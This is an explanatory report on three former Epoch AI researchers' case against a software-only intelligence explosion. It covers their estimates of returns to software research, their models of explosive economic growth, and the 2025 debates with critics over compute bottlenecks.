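# The case against an AI intelligence explosion driven by automated research: Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett

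## Who the three authors are and what they believed before 2025

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over improving AI, each generation builds a better one, and progress becomes far faster than human researchers could achieve. One version needs no new hardware. Automated researchers running on existing chips would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more automated researchers. This version is a software intelligence explosion, which the research group Epoch AI calls a software-only singularity.

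Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett doubt that automating AI research will cause an intelligence explosion. They are unusual among sceptics because they still expect AI to transform the economy, perhaps with explosive growth (around ten times today's rate or more). They expect this growth to come from broad automation, meaning AI that does ordinary work across the whole economy, with AI research as a small part of it.

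### The authors, Epoch AI and Mechanize

All three worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies what drives AI progress and forecasts its effects on the economy. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, according to Fortune. The recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle lists Besiroglu as a former research scientist at MIT and former strategy and operations lead at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Barnett was a data scientist at Metaculus and wrote scripts for the video channel Rational Animations. Erdil co-wrote the two papers that matter most for their early views.

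In April 2025 the three launched a company, Mechanize, whose investors include the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They measured its market by the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil 2025, *Announcing Mechanize Inc*). Mechanize builds training environments and sells them to the leading AI labs. Each environment imitates a piece of office work. A model gets a task, such as debugging an application, and the grade for its result is used as a reward signal in training. The company started with software engineering and aims eventually to automate all valuable work. Its founders therefore have a commercial interest in the automation of ordinary jobs. The research in this section predates the company.

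Google has since hired part of the team. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) covered the talks in August. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Business Insider, reports that by 12 September Google had completed the deal and Besiroglu and more than a dozen engineers had moved to Google DeepMind. Guive Assadi now runs Mechanize.

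### The software feedback loop

If someone finds an algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation, software efficiency has doubled. If AI systems do all the research, a lab can then run twice as many of them on the chips it already has, and they will find the next improvement sooner. But researchers pick the easy improvements first, so each further doubling takes more work than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that later debated the three authors, treats the problem as a question of which of these two effects is stronger.

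The economist Charles Jones wrote down an equation in 1995 that covers both. Applied to software, and without a constant that only sets the unit of time, it reads:

dS/dt = R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how well effort scales at a given moment. If λ is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

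While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can hire. Full automation ties R to S. On a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to S, and putting that into the equation gives

dS/dt ∝ S^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as software improves. When r is below 1, software still improves, but its growth rate falls.

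The outcome depends sharply on whether the true value of r is above or below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes a year. With λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take just under six years, and an unlimited number would fit into less than eight. Mathematicians call this a singularity, though physical limits would intervene. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% more time than the last, and the same thousandfold gain takes about twenty years. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

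### Estimating r

In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and their Epoch AI colleague Anson Ho set out to measure r in five areas of software. Their best-documented case, computer chess, shows that the quick method can go badly wrong when it estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs.

The chess data come from Stockfish, an open-source engine whose developers record the gain in playing strength from each new version. Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into equivalent savings of computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests run per day on the project's shared testing platform. Efficiency grew at 55% a year and testing at 23%, so the quick method gives an r of 2.4, well within the explosive range. They then fitted a version of the Jones equation with random noise to 255 data points, allowing for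 sudden jumps because Stockfish's adoption of a neural network in 2020 had caused one. The estimate fell to 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The quick method gives a higher figure because it attributes all the progress to the growth in testing, although testing at an unchanged rate would have produced a good part of it.

An r of 0.825 is just over one standard error below the threshold, so the chess data weakly suggest a fizzle but don't rule out the alternative. The estimate is also limited because it measures input by counting tests, which reflects experiments rather than researchers' thinking.

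The authors had much less evidence for the other four areas. For each, they had one average rate of improvement, over a period of four to twenty-one years, and a count of the people publishing on the subject. They couldn't fit a curve to a single data point, so they started with a deliberately vague prior, in which r had a median of 1 and could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.03 to 37, and updated it on that one observation.

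| Area | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

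Every median is above 1, but SAT solvers are the only case where the whole interval is above 1, and that estimate has the weakest basis. Its doubling time comes from a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, which the authors combined with the usual two-year doubling of hardware efficiency. The measures also don't quite match the theory. The feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a given chip can run, but the computer vision figure tracks the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure tracks how much experience a system needs.

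Epoch AI put most weight on chess and concluded that the data gave no strong evidence for a software singularity, while leaving it "very plausible" that r for software exceeds 1. That seems a fair reading of one decent estimate just below 1 and four poor ones above it. In March 2025, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* said that a software-only singularity might be "about as likely as not" if researcher effort were the only input. The essay rejects that condition because research also needs computing power for experiments.

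### Why they still expect explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds after disasters. World output now grows about 3% a year.

Their case starts from the premise that labour is the most important input to the economy. Firms can reinvest profits to get more machines, but they can't produce more workers that way, because population grows at its own pace. AI that could replace a human worker would remove that limit. Firms would reinvest output in more chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output.

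In its simplest form the model is Y = A·K^d, where Y is output and K is everything that investment can build, including AI workers. A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of inputs does not explain. If K doubles, output rises directly by a factor of 2^d, and if research effort doubles too, productivity eventually rises by a factor of 2^r. Growth therefore accelerates whenever d + r is greater than 1. Economists often set d at 1, reasoning that a second copy of every factory and every worker should double production, in which case any positive r is enough. Scarce land or energy could pull d below 1, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so growth would still accelerate as long as d stayed above about 0.68.

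This is why the same people can doubt an explosion driven by software alone and still expect one in the whole economy. With a fixed stock of chips, better software can't lead to more hardware, so r has to exceed 1 on its own. In a whole economy that reinvests its output, r only has to make up for any shortfall in d.

The figure of 0.32 is less certain than it looks. Erdil and colleagues' own reanalysis of Bloom's data gave about 0.25, which would raise the threshold for d to 0.75. More awkwardly, they could not establish that the number of researchers had a statistically significant effect on US productivity. This matters less than it might, because Erdil and Besiroglu also did the calculation with technology held constant.

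The key quantity in that calculation is the price of a digital worker. Growth passes 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. They used a published estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At the chip prices of the time, a digital worker would cost about $15,000, so the required saving rate was about 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country. If the brain does ten times as much computing, the required rate is 100%, and the argument fails at those prices. But the cost of computation had been halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that pace a tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

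Tasks in an economy are complementary inputs, so if some jobs resist automation, the tasks that stay scarce limit total output. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose people must still do 10% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, which is within the range economists find for capital and labour in the US. Even unlimited AI on all the other tasks would then raise output only a hundredfold, as workers move into the tasks that remain. This gain would happen only once, but it would still count as explosive growth if it arrived within about seventeen years. If people must do a quarter of tasks and the elasticity is one third, the limit falls to eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that numbers like these could block explosive growth, but they think the numbers are pessimistic.

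They went through nine objections and found none decisive. They took regulation among the most seriously, because training advanced AI requires large and visible computing facilities. But they argued that the size of the reward would weigh against it, and they cited Britain's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and Parliament had given up the bans by the 1840s. In response to objections about land and energy, they calculated that humanity could build on about a hundred times more land than it does now and use about a thousand times more energy. They thought a slow rollout, with physical work automated last, was coherent but unlikely to take more than thirty or forty years.

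They concluded that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI that can do most or all human work is developed this century. The wording matches the 2025 line on software, but this claim is about the whole economy. They also called any probability below 20% unreasonably low, and warned against high confidence in either direction because they were applying the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

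*GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, turns this reasoning into a full simulation. Investment pays for chips and for research into hardware and software, which determine effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can perform and how many digital workers are available for them. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The loop includes software progress, but also chip factories and data centres, which take time and money to build. The model ignores the supply of training data and any productivity growth from outside AI. In its basic version, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses all investment, so the simulated economy starts investing in automation well before real investors could be sure of a return.

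## The 2025 argument that ordinary work matters more than research

In March 2025, a month before launching Mechanize, Erdil and Barnett published the essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* with Epoch AI. They challenged the heads of the leading AI labs, and began with three who expect AI to matter mainly through research and development (R&D). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had listed five ways AI could benefit humanity, including research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had talked about AI curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI was closer to Erdil and Barnett's view and compared AI to the transistor, which spread throughout the economy, but he too expected AI's effect on science to "surpass everything else".

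Chris Leong, commenting on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, thought this was an unfair way to start. Leong argued that the lab heads wanted to convince people that AI's impact could be massive, and mostly weren't trying to divide that impact between research and everything else. Leong added that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to measured output. Both points seem right, but Erdil and Barnett could still be correct about the economics.

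They accept that a technology that automated all research, and only research, would raise annual economic growth by at least a few percentage points. But they deny that research would be the most valuable use of AI, because AI that could do a scientist's whole job could also do most other jobs, and they expect those to be worth more in total.

### What research has contributed to growth

Their evidence is US growth between 1988 and 2022, when labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year. TFP growth supplied about 0.8 points of that. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits privately funded research with about 0.2 points. Public money pays for only about a quarter of American research, but its benefits spread further. The economists Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that publicly funded research produces about a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research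 therefore supplied about 0.4 points, or roughly 20% of the growth in labour productivity.

Capital deepening, meaning more machines and buildings per worker, supplied about half. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Erdil and Barnett checked this against spending. Capital deepening contributed about five times as much as private research, which matches the roughly $5 trillion a year the US spends on capital investment and $1 trillion on private research. But firms decide what to spend by the profits they expect to keep, so the comparison leaves out benefits that go to others. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge this objection and doubt that the missing benefits are large enough to change the result.

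The 20% figure is probably too low for a different reason. When research raises productivity, machines become more profitable, so firms buy more of them. Growth accounting records those purchases as capital deepening, although firms wouldn't have made them without the research. In the standard growth model with a labour share of 0.6, the long-run effect of 0.4 points of TFP growth is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 points. That is 35% of labour productivity growth, which is still a minority share but well above 20%.

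Research's past share of growth is a poor guide to what an enormous increase in research would do, because that share depends on how fast research effort was growing at the time. A more useful measure is the output elasticity of an input, which is the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. Erdil and Barnett put labour's elasticity at about 0.6 and guess that it is around five times that of research, which implies about 0.12 for research. If all TFP growth came from research, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, the figure would be about 0.3. Erdil and Barnett call that assumption unsupported, but point out that even then research would have only half the elasticity of labour. Doubling labour would raise output by 52%, while doubling research would raise it by 9% with the lower elasticity or 23% with the higher one. Allowing for the extra investment that higher output brings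 would increase the elasticities of labour and research in the same proportion, so labour's would still be larger.

At an elasticity of 0.12, research effort growing by a little over 3% a year contributes 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. If AI multiplied research effort a hundredfold in a decade, the same elasticity would give nearly 6% growth a year from research alone, and an elasticity of 0.3 would give about 15%. These figures are long extrapolations from small changes, but they show why the authors can attribute 20% of past growth to research and also concede that automating it would add whole percentage points.

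### How the answer depends on the number of AI workers

The elasticities compare the effects of doubling different inputs, but some inputs cost far more to double than others. Erdil and Barnett estimate that the economy spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Enough AI workers to double the whole workforce would therefore multiply the research workforce by 21 if they all did research. The table uses the elasticities above to compare assigning every AI worker to ordinary work with assigning every AI worker to research.

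| AI workers, relative to today's workforce | Output if all do ordinary work | Output if all do research, elasticity 0.12 | Output if all do research, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | ×1.06 | ×1.14 | ×1.39 |
| Equal | ×1.5 | ×1.4 | ×2.5 |
| Ten times | ×4.2 | ×1.9 | ×4.9 |
| A hundred times | ×16 | ×2.5 | ×9.8 |

This rough calculation assumes that laboratories expand along with their staff, leaves out the years that research takes to pay off, and holds other capital fixed. On these numbers, research is the better use of AI workers until they number about three quarters of today's workforce with the lower elasticity, or about 18 times today's workforce with the higher one. Beyond that point, ordinary work is the better use.

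Erdil and Barnett's argument is good when applied to a world with abundant AI labour, the same world in which Erdil and Besiroglu expected increasing returns to scale. Their claim that research won't supply most of AI's economic value "at any point in the future" is weaker.

For the early period, they rely more on an argument about who gets the profit. On the podcast Epoch After Hours, Erdil and Barnett discussed the claim that researchers create enormous benefits for which nobody pays them. Erdil found it implausible. Barnett replied that even if it were true, a company such as Anthropic wouldn't devote much of its computing power to biological research, because other people would get most of the revenue. This argument is reasonable for biology but works much less well for AI research, because a lab that finds a better algorithm can use it immediately. For AI research, they rely instead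 on the argument that experiments need computing power.

### Is research easier to automate?

Reasoning models are good at mathematics and programming, so many people expect AI to automate science first and everything else afterwards. Erdil and Barnett tested this using 14 tasks that O*NET, a US survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged whether AI could do each task by abstract reasoning alone, in which they included writing, coding and mathematics. They decided it could do six, such as writing journal articles and applying for grants, but not others, such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and procedures, was among the six.

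They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use and those that need physical presence. They concluded from the results that much research involves physical work or what they call agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps and adapt when something goes wrong.

Labels like these are fairly good evidence about physical work, since it's easy to tell whether someone has to touch a tissue sample, but much weaker evidence about the rest. The authors decided that planning a study needs more than abstract reasoning but that advising health departments doesn't, and a reader could reasonably reverse both. Counting tasks also doesn't measure the hours or value involved, and a laboratory could leave the bench work to human technicians while AI did the planning and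 analysis. Most importantly for an intelligence explosion, medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. The need for agency could still hold up the automation of AI research, but the need for physical lab work won't.

In the podcast, the two authors gave a more general reason to expect ordinary abilities to come late. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. Erdil's version uses how much people differ in an ability to judge how hard it will be for AI to match. Computer chess needed about five orders of magnitude more computation, as well as better software, to get from a middling club player to a world champion. People vary this much at chess because evolution never optimised them for it, so AI could pass them without matching any ability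 that evolution had spent long optimising. People differ much less in their ability to handle objects or carry out a simple plan, which suggests that evolution has already optimised those abilities and that they will be harder for AI to match.

Erdil's example was a version of Anthropic's Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. It could probably have explained to a player how to get out of the Mount Moon cave, but it got stuck there itself for days. Erdil admitted that the evolutionary argument has counterexamples. The argument also implies that programming and mathematics will be automated early, and AI research involves a lot of both. It supports the authors' prediction only if the agency needed for AI research is about as hard to automate as the agency needed for an ordinary office job.

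Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have taken over many research tasks without causing an explosion of discoveries. They inferred that research tasks are complementary, so the tasks left to people hold back the whole process. In the podcast, Erdil applied the same reasoning to mathematics. He argued that science needs mathematics, but that it is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it alone wouldn't produce a flood of new technologies.

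Leong objected that coding tools had only recently become good and that most organisations hadn't yet adapted to them. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, argued that the remaining bottlenecks are largely human, since a scientist takes decades to train and can manage only a few hours of hard thinking a day. Also, if tasks are strongly complementary, automating most of them should bring small gains and automating the last ones large gains. Both sides should therefore expect slow progress under partial automation, so observing it doesn't settle what full automation would do.

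### The predicted order of events

Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs across many industries before it can fully take over research. They expect AI to become capable of new tasks gradually, mainly because labs keep adding computing power. They also expect several years or even decades of disruptive automation before growth accelerates sharply. They call this a "general automation explosion" rather than an "intelligence explosion".

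If AI transforms the economy only after displacing workers on a large scale, the public will have noticed by then, so it would be a mistake to plan as if opinion will stay where it was in 2025. The authors also expected AI labs to earn more from systems that browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office work than from a "Nobel Laureate"-level assistant for biologists.

The prediction is about full automation of research, so large gains in researchers' productivity wouldn't refute it. It would clearly fail if a lab completely automated its own research while most office work elsewhere was unchanged. In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI could automate AI research was still "Not yet".

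The argument doesn't depend on AI progress being slow. In the podcast, Erdil expected it to take about 35 years for growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett expected 10 to 15 years. Both rejected Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a data center", and Barnett expected the main value to come from a country of AIs doing very ordinary work. Erdil admitted he had been too pessimistic about progress in mathematics and about the labs' revenue. He considered the mistake about revenue more important because revenue reflects how much useful work AI does.

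### Horsepower and medicine

Besiroglu, who didn't co-write the March essay, made a similar case in an interview with Patel shortly after Mechanize's launch. He said that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Raw power did increase dramatically, but agriculture, transport, law and finance changed alongside it, and people moved from the countryside into cities. On this view, very smart AI will be one part of a much wider change. The comparison is a useful warning against explaining everything by one cause. But it leaves out the feature that makes an intelligence explosion seem possible, which is that an AI researcher might design a better AI researcher, something steam engines couldn't do for themselves.

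Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that medicine advances slowly mainly because the world economy is too small to supply what radical new treatments would need. They wrote that no amount of medical research could have produced a modern MRI scanner in 1925. Its superconducting magnet needs liquid helium, and reliable helium plants and distribution networks didn't exist until the middle of the century. The sensitive radio electronics it uses were very underdeveloped until the 1940s, and affordable computers fast enough to turn its signals into images arrived only in the 1970s.

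Their other main example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it remained largely a laboratory curiosity until wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible in the 1940s. Engineers used expertise from the mass production of explosives, aviation fuel and rubber. Vaccines later benefited similarly from refrigeration, which the food industry had developed for its own purposes.

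These cases are good evidence that medical research alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence that research in general matters little, because much of what was missing in 1925 came from research in physics, electronics and computing. An advocate of automated research could say that AI would work on those fields too. Barnett and colleagues would presumably answer that somebody still has to build the helium plants, and they are surely right about that.

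### The objection that AI research will come first

The most substantial early criticism was *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D automation?*, posted on the EA Forum by the pseudonymous OscarD on 28 March 2025. OscarD accepted much of the economics and suggested deferring to the authors at least moderately, but still thought it more likely than not that the labs would automate AI research first and that this would lead to broader automation.

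One reason was cost. The first AI workers may be expensive to run and in short supply, so companies will use them where they replace the highest salaries, and AI researchers are extremely well paid. This fits the arithmetic above, in which research is the better use while AI workers are scarce. OscarD also argued that:

- exceptional ability makes a much bigger difference in research than in most jobs;
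- research can tolerate many mistakes, because a few excellent ideas matter more than a lot of bad ones;
- AI research faces little regulation;
- AI companies understand AI research better than any other work and have private records of it to train on.

The point about mistakes is weaker than it looks, as OscarD partly conceded in a footnote, because labs have to spend scarce computing power to find out which ideas are bad. The point about the companies' own knowledge seems the strongest, because a lab can decide to automate its own staff's work without persuading customers to change anything, whereas broad automation depends on thousands of other firms.

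OscarD added that the use of AI that produces the most growth might not be the most important strategically. Automating research in chips, cyber operations and weapons could increase a country's power more than automating shops and offices, and competing governments may prefer it. The essay was about economic value, so it doesn't really address this.

OscarD's last complaint was that Erdil and Barnett had ignored research on chip technology, where AI could find better designs that in turn speed up AI. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* separates this from a loop in chip production, where AI helps to make more chips, and gives about an 80% chance that the production loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. Erdil and Barnett have less reason to dispute that estimate, because making far more chips means automating factories and their suppliers.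 As OscarD noted, an explosion that involves investment and chip manufacturing is close to what they already expect.

Barnett answered other critics after sharing the essay on LessWrong in April 2025. One reader asked whether the authors didn't believe that AI would ever surpass people. Barnett replied that he expected it to do so in virtually all domains in the long run, and saw no conflict with the essay. When the reader then suggested that curing disease and ageing would be worth more than anything else, Barnett distinguished formal research from technological progress, which also requires infrastructure, tools and other people's labour, both to invent new technology and to get it to the people who need it. The claim was only that automating research alone would raise output by significantly less than automating other labour.

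That distinction clears up a confusion, but it also makes the claim easier to defend. Automating nearly all other labour should raise output more than automating research, because there is so much more of it. How a lab should use a limited number of AI workers and how fast AI itself improves are separate questions. Research could contribute a small part of the growth in output and still determine when AI becomes able to do everyone else's work.

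Leong, posting as casebash in *casebash's shortform*, called Mechanize irresponsible for starting with software engineering. Barnett's reply addressed AI research more directly. Barnett argued that a software singularity was unlikely, so automating software engineering offered no extremely large gains beyond its significant and growing share of white-collar wages. Barnett would have favoured the work even if a singularity were likely, because faster AI progress would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today without predictably causing long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. Leong asked whether a singularity was unlikely enough to "bet the house on it".

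## The 2025 dispute over whether computing power limits AI research

A software intelligence explosion would multiply the number of automated researchers without adding experimental compute, the chips they use to test their ideas. In 2025, the main technical dispute between Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett and their critics was whether the lack of additional compute would stall the explosion.

### Evidence that progress follows compute

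In their March essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett relied largely on the observation that, of the software fields they compared, AI had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in experimental compute, each at three- to fourfold a year. On Patel's podcast in April, Besiroglu said that traditional software had become about 30% more efficient each year, roughly matching hardware. He said AI software had improved at the same rate until the deep learning era, when both its progress and the growth in compute sped up.

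Besiroglu also observed that new algorithms and architectures tend to come from labs with many chips, and rarely from universities. Several of the biggest recent advances involved using hardware better. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, takes advantage of parallel chips. FlashAttention speeds up one of the transformer's core operations. Developers can use the Chinchilla scaling law to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data.

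Patel doubted that the correlation was causal, noting that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that this can happen when inputs are complementary, since either can be the bottleneck and a badly run lab will waste its chips. That's a fair answer, but it also means we can't learn much from comparing labs. Labs with more chips also hire many of the best researchers, which could explain their record just as well. Erdil and Barnett conceded that the matching growth rates couldn't show how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

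Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, added an argument that doesn't rely on correlation. He thought that most important innovations work only at large compute scales, whereas researchers usually treat software efficiency as a multiplier that cuts costs equally at every scale. If he is right, automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips might find excellent algorithms that they couldn't use. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Erdil and Besiroglu co-wrote, had already noted a sign of this: older architectures such as the LSTM can beat the transformer at small scale.

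The best later evidence supports Erdil. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 2024 paper's estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without modern refinements, and found that most of the refinements brought small gains that didn't grow with scale and totaled less than tenfold. The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers did grow with scale. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. This switch and the Chinchilla rebalancing made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for frontier scale are extrapolations.

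Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer another reading of this result in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They suggest that labs may have found algorithms suited to ever-larger training runs because they were building ever-larger runs. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms, though nobody knows how much they would find.

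### How low the ceiling might be

Erdil and Barnett had no measurement of how badly scarce compute would hold back abundant researchers, so they borrowed one from US manufacturing. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital there at 0.7. The standard formula for turning such a figure into a prediction is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

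Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, human or automated. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and the parameter ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), so an elasticity of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.43.

If today's compute, labour and pace all equal 1 and α is 0.5, multiplying labour by ten while holding compute fixed makes the labour term 10^(−0.43), or about 0.37. The average of this and the compute term, which stays at 1, is 0.69, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.33, gives a pace of 2.4. A hundred times the labour gives 3.7. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the pace approaches a maximum of 0.5^(−2.33), or about five times today's.

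The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

| Elasticity | ρ | Pace with 10× labour | With 100× | With 100,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 316 | none |

A cap on the pace of software progress doesn't limit how far software can eventually improve. But Erdil and Barnett also wrote that an elasticity of 0.7 would make an explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They didn't show their working, but the result could plausibly follow from the Jones equation. If r is 1 and unlimited labour raises effective research fivefold, ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves, and growth is back to its starting rate after a fivefold gain.

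The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight α. With the same elasticity, the ceiling is about 2.6 if compute has two thirds of the weight and about 13 if it has one third. The essay acknowledged that its evidence was of low quality, and that AI research might be an unusual field with an elasticity of 1 or more.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson considered the compute limit the best objection to a software explosion and answered it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025). He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100, but he gave several reasons to distrust all of these estimates as a guide to AI research.

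The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to be higher when measured over longer periods. Charles Jones attributes this to firms eventually inventing methods suited to whatever inputs they have, and Davidson thought that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research this way in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because finding out which new methods work would require experiments.

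Economists also count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are, but an explosion would produce better researchers as well as more of them. Davidson cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

Davidson found the ceilings implausibly low. He doubted that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up progress by less than tenfold, and was sceptical of any ceiling below thirtyfold. He argued that they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every layer of the software, most of which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He also thought that AI could improve by several routes, such as better tools around existing models or models that generate their own training data, and that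 only one of them has to avoid the compute limit. But he acknowledged that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling. Both sides are relying on intuition about how high the ceiling is.

His most important argument is that research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run, which rises as software becomes more efficient. Software that is twice as efficient lets a lab run twice as many experiments on the same chips, provided the models in the experiments stay equally capable. Labour and experiments then grow together. If they grow at the same rate, neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and an explosion again requires only that r exceed 1, whatever the elasticity.

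Sceptics can answer that the useful experiments are "near-frontier" ones, close in size to a lab's largest training run. Better algorithms don't let a lab run more of these, because they make the largest run more powerful in the same proportion. Davidson replied that labs might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also argued that training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the previous decade, which sharply reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments. Algorithmic progress hadn't slowed as a result.

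The second rejoinder looked strong in April 2025, but Gundlach and colleagues' work has since weakened it. Much of the measured progress may have come from the growth of training runs, which would soon stop with a fixed stock of chips.

A commenter on Davidson's note objected that the formula assumes labour and compute are in balance today. If one slow researcher had all of today's chips, the same formula and numbers would imply that billions of superintelligent colleagues could speed up that researcher's progress only about fivefold, which is absurd. The commenter added that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human labour had grown by three or four. If the two were strongly complementary, labour should by now be the bottleneck and labs should be spending a shrinking share of their money on chips.

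Davidson agreed that this counted heavily against the simple version of the model. He defended the assumption of balance by arguing that labs pay researchers enormous salaries and also want more chips, so both researchers and chips must still be useful. He also thought the objection was weaker against the near-frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown by orders of magnitude.

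Davidson's best guess was that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, as the table shows, limited compute slows research only a little over the first tenfold increase in labour, but a great deal by the time labour has grown 100,000-fold.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, in which automated research produces superintelligence within a few years. When a sceptical reader complained that the group's model assumed a software explosion, one of its forecasters denied it, pointing out that a substantial share of the simulations contained no explosion and that in the slowest tenth superintelligence arrived after 2100. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter later noted that the group's models are built around a bottleneck in experimental compute. So both sides accept that compute limits research but disagree about how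 much.

Kokotajlo had asked human AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. Patel reported that they said about a third as much. If progress is proportional to a power of compute, the exponent is ln 3/ln 30, or about 0.32. Kokotajlo chose a thirtieth because he supposed that automated researchers would think thirty times faster than people, so each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. If they did thirty times as much thinking and were a third as productive per hour of thought, progress would still be ten times faster.

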